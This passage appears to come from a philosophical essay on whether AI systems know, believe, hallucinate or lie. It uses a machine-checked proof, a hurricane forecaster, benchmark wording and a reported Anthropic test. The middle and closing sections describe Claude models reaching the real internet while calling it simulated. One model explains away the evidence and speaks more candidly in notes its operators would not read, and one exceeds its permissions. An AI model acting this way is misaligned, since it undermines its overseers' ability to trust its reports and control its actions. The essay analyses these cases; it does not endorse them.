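It is harder to say whether Claude knows the theorem. Its weights don't change while it works, so a new session will have no trace of the discovery unless developers train Claude further or the session has access to the proof or the news. The best candidate for knowing the theorem is Claude together with the files it can consult, but it would still have to believe what they contain. The checker is a poor candidate because it only accepts or rejects steps and has no beliefs about primes.

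The ability account gives a good reason to credit the whole group. Suppose nine out of ten steps a language model proposes are wrong, but a checker rejects every wrong one. Together they will never prove a falsehood, even though the language model is very unreliable by itself. The model-based account is the least helpful here, because the proof doesn't show whether Claude has a good internal model of the primes. Such a model would let Claude answer related questions and see why the theorem holds.

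### Did the model know where it was?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of several Claude models that had access to the real internet during tests, although they were told they didn't. In July the company had said the models seemed to believe everything was simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

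Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model Claude Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the evidence likely to be real. During the test, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence as real only about 1% of the time. So it could recognise the signs, but usually explained them away or ignored the issue. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since a direct question draws attention to a possibility the model had little reason to consider while working on something else.

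The researchers then replayed parts of the test with stronger clues. At one point in the test, the model said the internet might be real in about 11% of replays. Adding evidence that it was real raised that share to 88%, but the model went on acting in much the same way. However, when a message stated outright that the model had reached the public internet, the model always abandoned its original plan.

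On the propositional account, this suggests that the model suspected the truth but didn't fully believe it. If it had already fully believed that its surroundings were real, the explicit message should have made little difference. The message may also have worked partly as an instruction to stop, so the evidence isn't decisive. The model did have excellent grounds for the belief, and we could say it should have known.

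On the model-based account, the verdict depends on how the model represented its surroundings, regardless of what it wrote about them. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model called its surroundings simulated in its reasoning, a tool that describes activations in words indicated that it represented them as real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive. Even if the signal was genuine, it was absent in most of these cases and doesn't seem to have guided what the model did. Piccinini and Hetherington require a representation to guide action when needed, so on their account, too, the model probably didn't know its surroundings were real, although it had the ability to find out.

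The verdict differs among the Claude models in the assessment. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was dealing with a real company, so on all three accounts it plausibly knew this. Its mistake was about what it had permission to do.

### Benchmarks and hallucinations

A benchmark score can hide the differences between these cases. Suppose two chatbots are tested on 100 questions, each with ten possible wordings. The first answers 70 questions correctly in every wording and the remaining 30 incorrectly in every wording. The second answers every question correctly in seven of its ten wordings. If the benchmark picks one wording of each question at random, both chatbots will score about 70%. If a question counts as correct only when the chatbot gets all ten wordings right, the first still scores 70% and the second scores zero. The lookup table scores 100% under both methods.

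Rewording is therefore a good test of belief but a poor test for an internal model. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that most current factual benchmarks are narrow sets of questions with fixed sources, and proposes testing whether a system keeps its information accurate as new facts arrive. For example, a system that learns that Leo XIV is the new pope should also update any statements about the Catholic Church's views that depend on who is pope. The table would fail this test because someone has to change each entry separately.

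The meaning of "hallucination" also depends on which requirement a system fails to meet. *The Polite Liar* gives the example of a chatbot that said it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo and, when challenged, admitted that it had no way to tell the time. If the time had happened to be correct, the answer would still be a hallucination in the sense of a statement without adequate support, but not in the sense of a false statement.

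Neither definition works well for the hurricane model. A forecast that misses by 100 km is strictly false, but it would be odd to call it a hallucination when it is the best forecast available. Measuring the size of the error is more useful than labeling the forecast. For the changeable chatbot, it also helps to know whether its information about the garden is wrong or it failed to use information it had. More accurate training text might fix the first problem but not the second.

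### Judging only the output

*The Polite Liar* proposes avoiding the dispute about knowledge by assessing only what a system says. A chatbot that states something without qualification presents it as something people can rely on. On this proposal, we should ask whether the evidence available to the system supports such a strong claim, not whether the system believes it.

The proposal also explains why good internal estimates of confidence aren't enough. Suppose that a chatbot assigns a confidence of 70% to each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right. But if it states every answer as a plain fact, readers will trust the 15 wrong ones as much as the rest. *The Polite Liar* suggests comparing the strength of a claim with its support by a ratio:

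Φ = expected confidence / expected evidence support.

A value near 1 means that confidence and support are in proportion, and a value well above 1 means that the system expresses more confidence than its support justifies. The paper proposes measuring confidence by how much an answer hedges, and support by, for example, how closely the answer agrees with reliable documents. It states that nobody can use the ratio yet. One reason is that hedging and agreement are scored on different scales, so their ratio means little.

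The ratio would be clearer if both numbers were probabilities. If readers take a plain statement to be 98% certain, and such statements by the chatbot are right 70% of the time, Φ is 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4. But this assumes that support depends on reliability, which internalists deny. We would also have to decide which statements are similar enough to count together, which is the same problem reliabilists face when they describe a process.

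Still, the proposal has advantages. People who ask about the garden need to know how far to trust the answer, and whether the chatbot has beliefs matters little to them. Outsiders can often check a chatbot's claims against its sources without seeing its weights. The proposal also works well for the Riemann hypothesis, because anyone can judge the support for the theorem without deciding who or what knows it.

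It is least adequate for Claude Mythos 5. We can say that the evidence didn't justify the model's statements that everything was simulated. But a developer who wants to prevent similar behaviour needs to know whether the model failed to recognise the evidence, recognised it and reasoned badly, or said something it didn't believe. Each would need a different remedy, and all three could produce the same words.

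*The Polite Liar* also claims that training on human ratings makes chatbots indifferent to truth, because raters prefer fluent, confident answers. It presents no new experiments to support this. The claim seems too strong for current systems, because developers now also reward answers that pass automatic checks, but people may still reward confidence where no check exists.

### When to rely on an answer

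Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, also set aside whether AI systems have justified beliefs. They focus on what they call epistemic agents, systems that pursue information on their own and affect what people believe. They propose that such a system should be demonstrably competent, make claims that others can test and correct, and behave as we would expect an honest and careful person to, such as by admitting what it doesn't know.

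This approach favors some accounts of knowledge over others. Marchal and colleagues take the reliabilist view that a system's outputs can be justified without the system understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. But they also want the system to explain on request what evidence it used and when its conclusion would no longer hold, which is close to Sellars's demand for reasons.

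But explanations aren't always necessary. The hurricane model can't give reasons and its developers can't fully explain its success, but people can check each forecast against the storm within days. The Lean proof is nearly unreadable, yet the checks are an excellent reason to accept the theorem. Marchal and colleagues themselves note that detailed explanations can make people trust a system too much. People need some effective way to discover mistakes, and an explanation is most useful where they have no better one.

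The hurricane model's past success is good evidence that it will forecast similar storms well, but weaker evidence that it will do so for a storm in unprecedented conditions. Knowing what the system represents would help in that case, as it did for the taxi networks when they had to take detours.

People may also need more than accuracy. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest track errors overall, but they jumped back and forth while the official forecast shifted gradually. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. According to Local 10, the center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts consistent, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing. An official could reasonably believe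 that the AI system knows more about where the storm is going and still base the evacuation on the human forecast.

### What makes a falsehood a lie

On the usual view, a liar says something they believe to be false in order to deceive someone. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit, his term for speaking without caring whether what one says is true. *The Polite Liar* uses this distinction to argue that chatbots typically bullshit rather than lie. On this account, the chatbot that invented a time in Tokyo needn't have believed that it was some other time.

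We can't separate these cases by outputs alone, because a liar, a bullshitter and someone who is honestly mistaken can all say the same thing. We need evidence about what the system accepts. A defender of the propositional account could get some of this evidence from a probe, if it detected that the system represented its statement as false. On the model-based account, we would look for a conflict between the statement and the internal model that guides the system's actions.

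The evidence about Claude Mythos 5 doesn't establish that it lied. It admitted that it might be causing real harm 27% of the time when a question came as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. It also contradicted itself when the researchers pressed it, so its answers can't all have been honest reports of the same belief. But Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and people also contradict themselves when they reason badly towards a conclusion they want. The case that it lied would be much stronger if it had called everything simulated while taking precautions that made sense only on the real internet.
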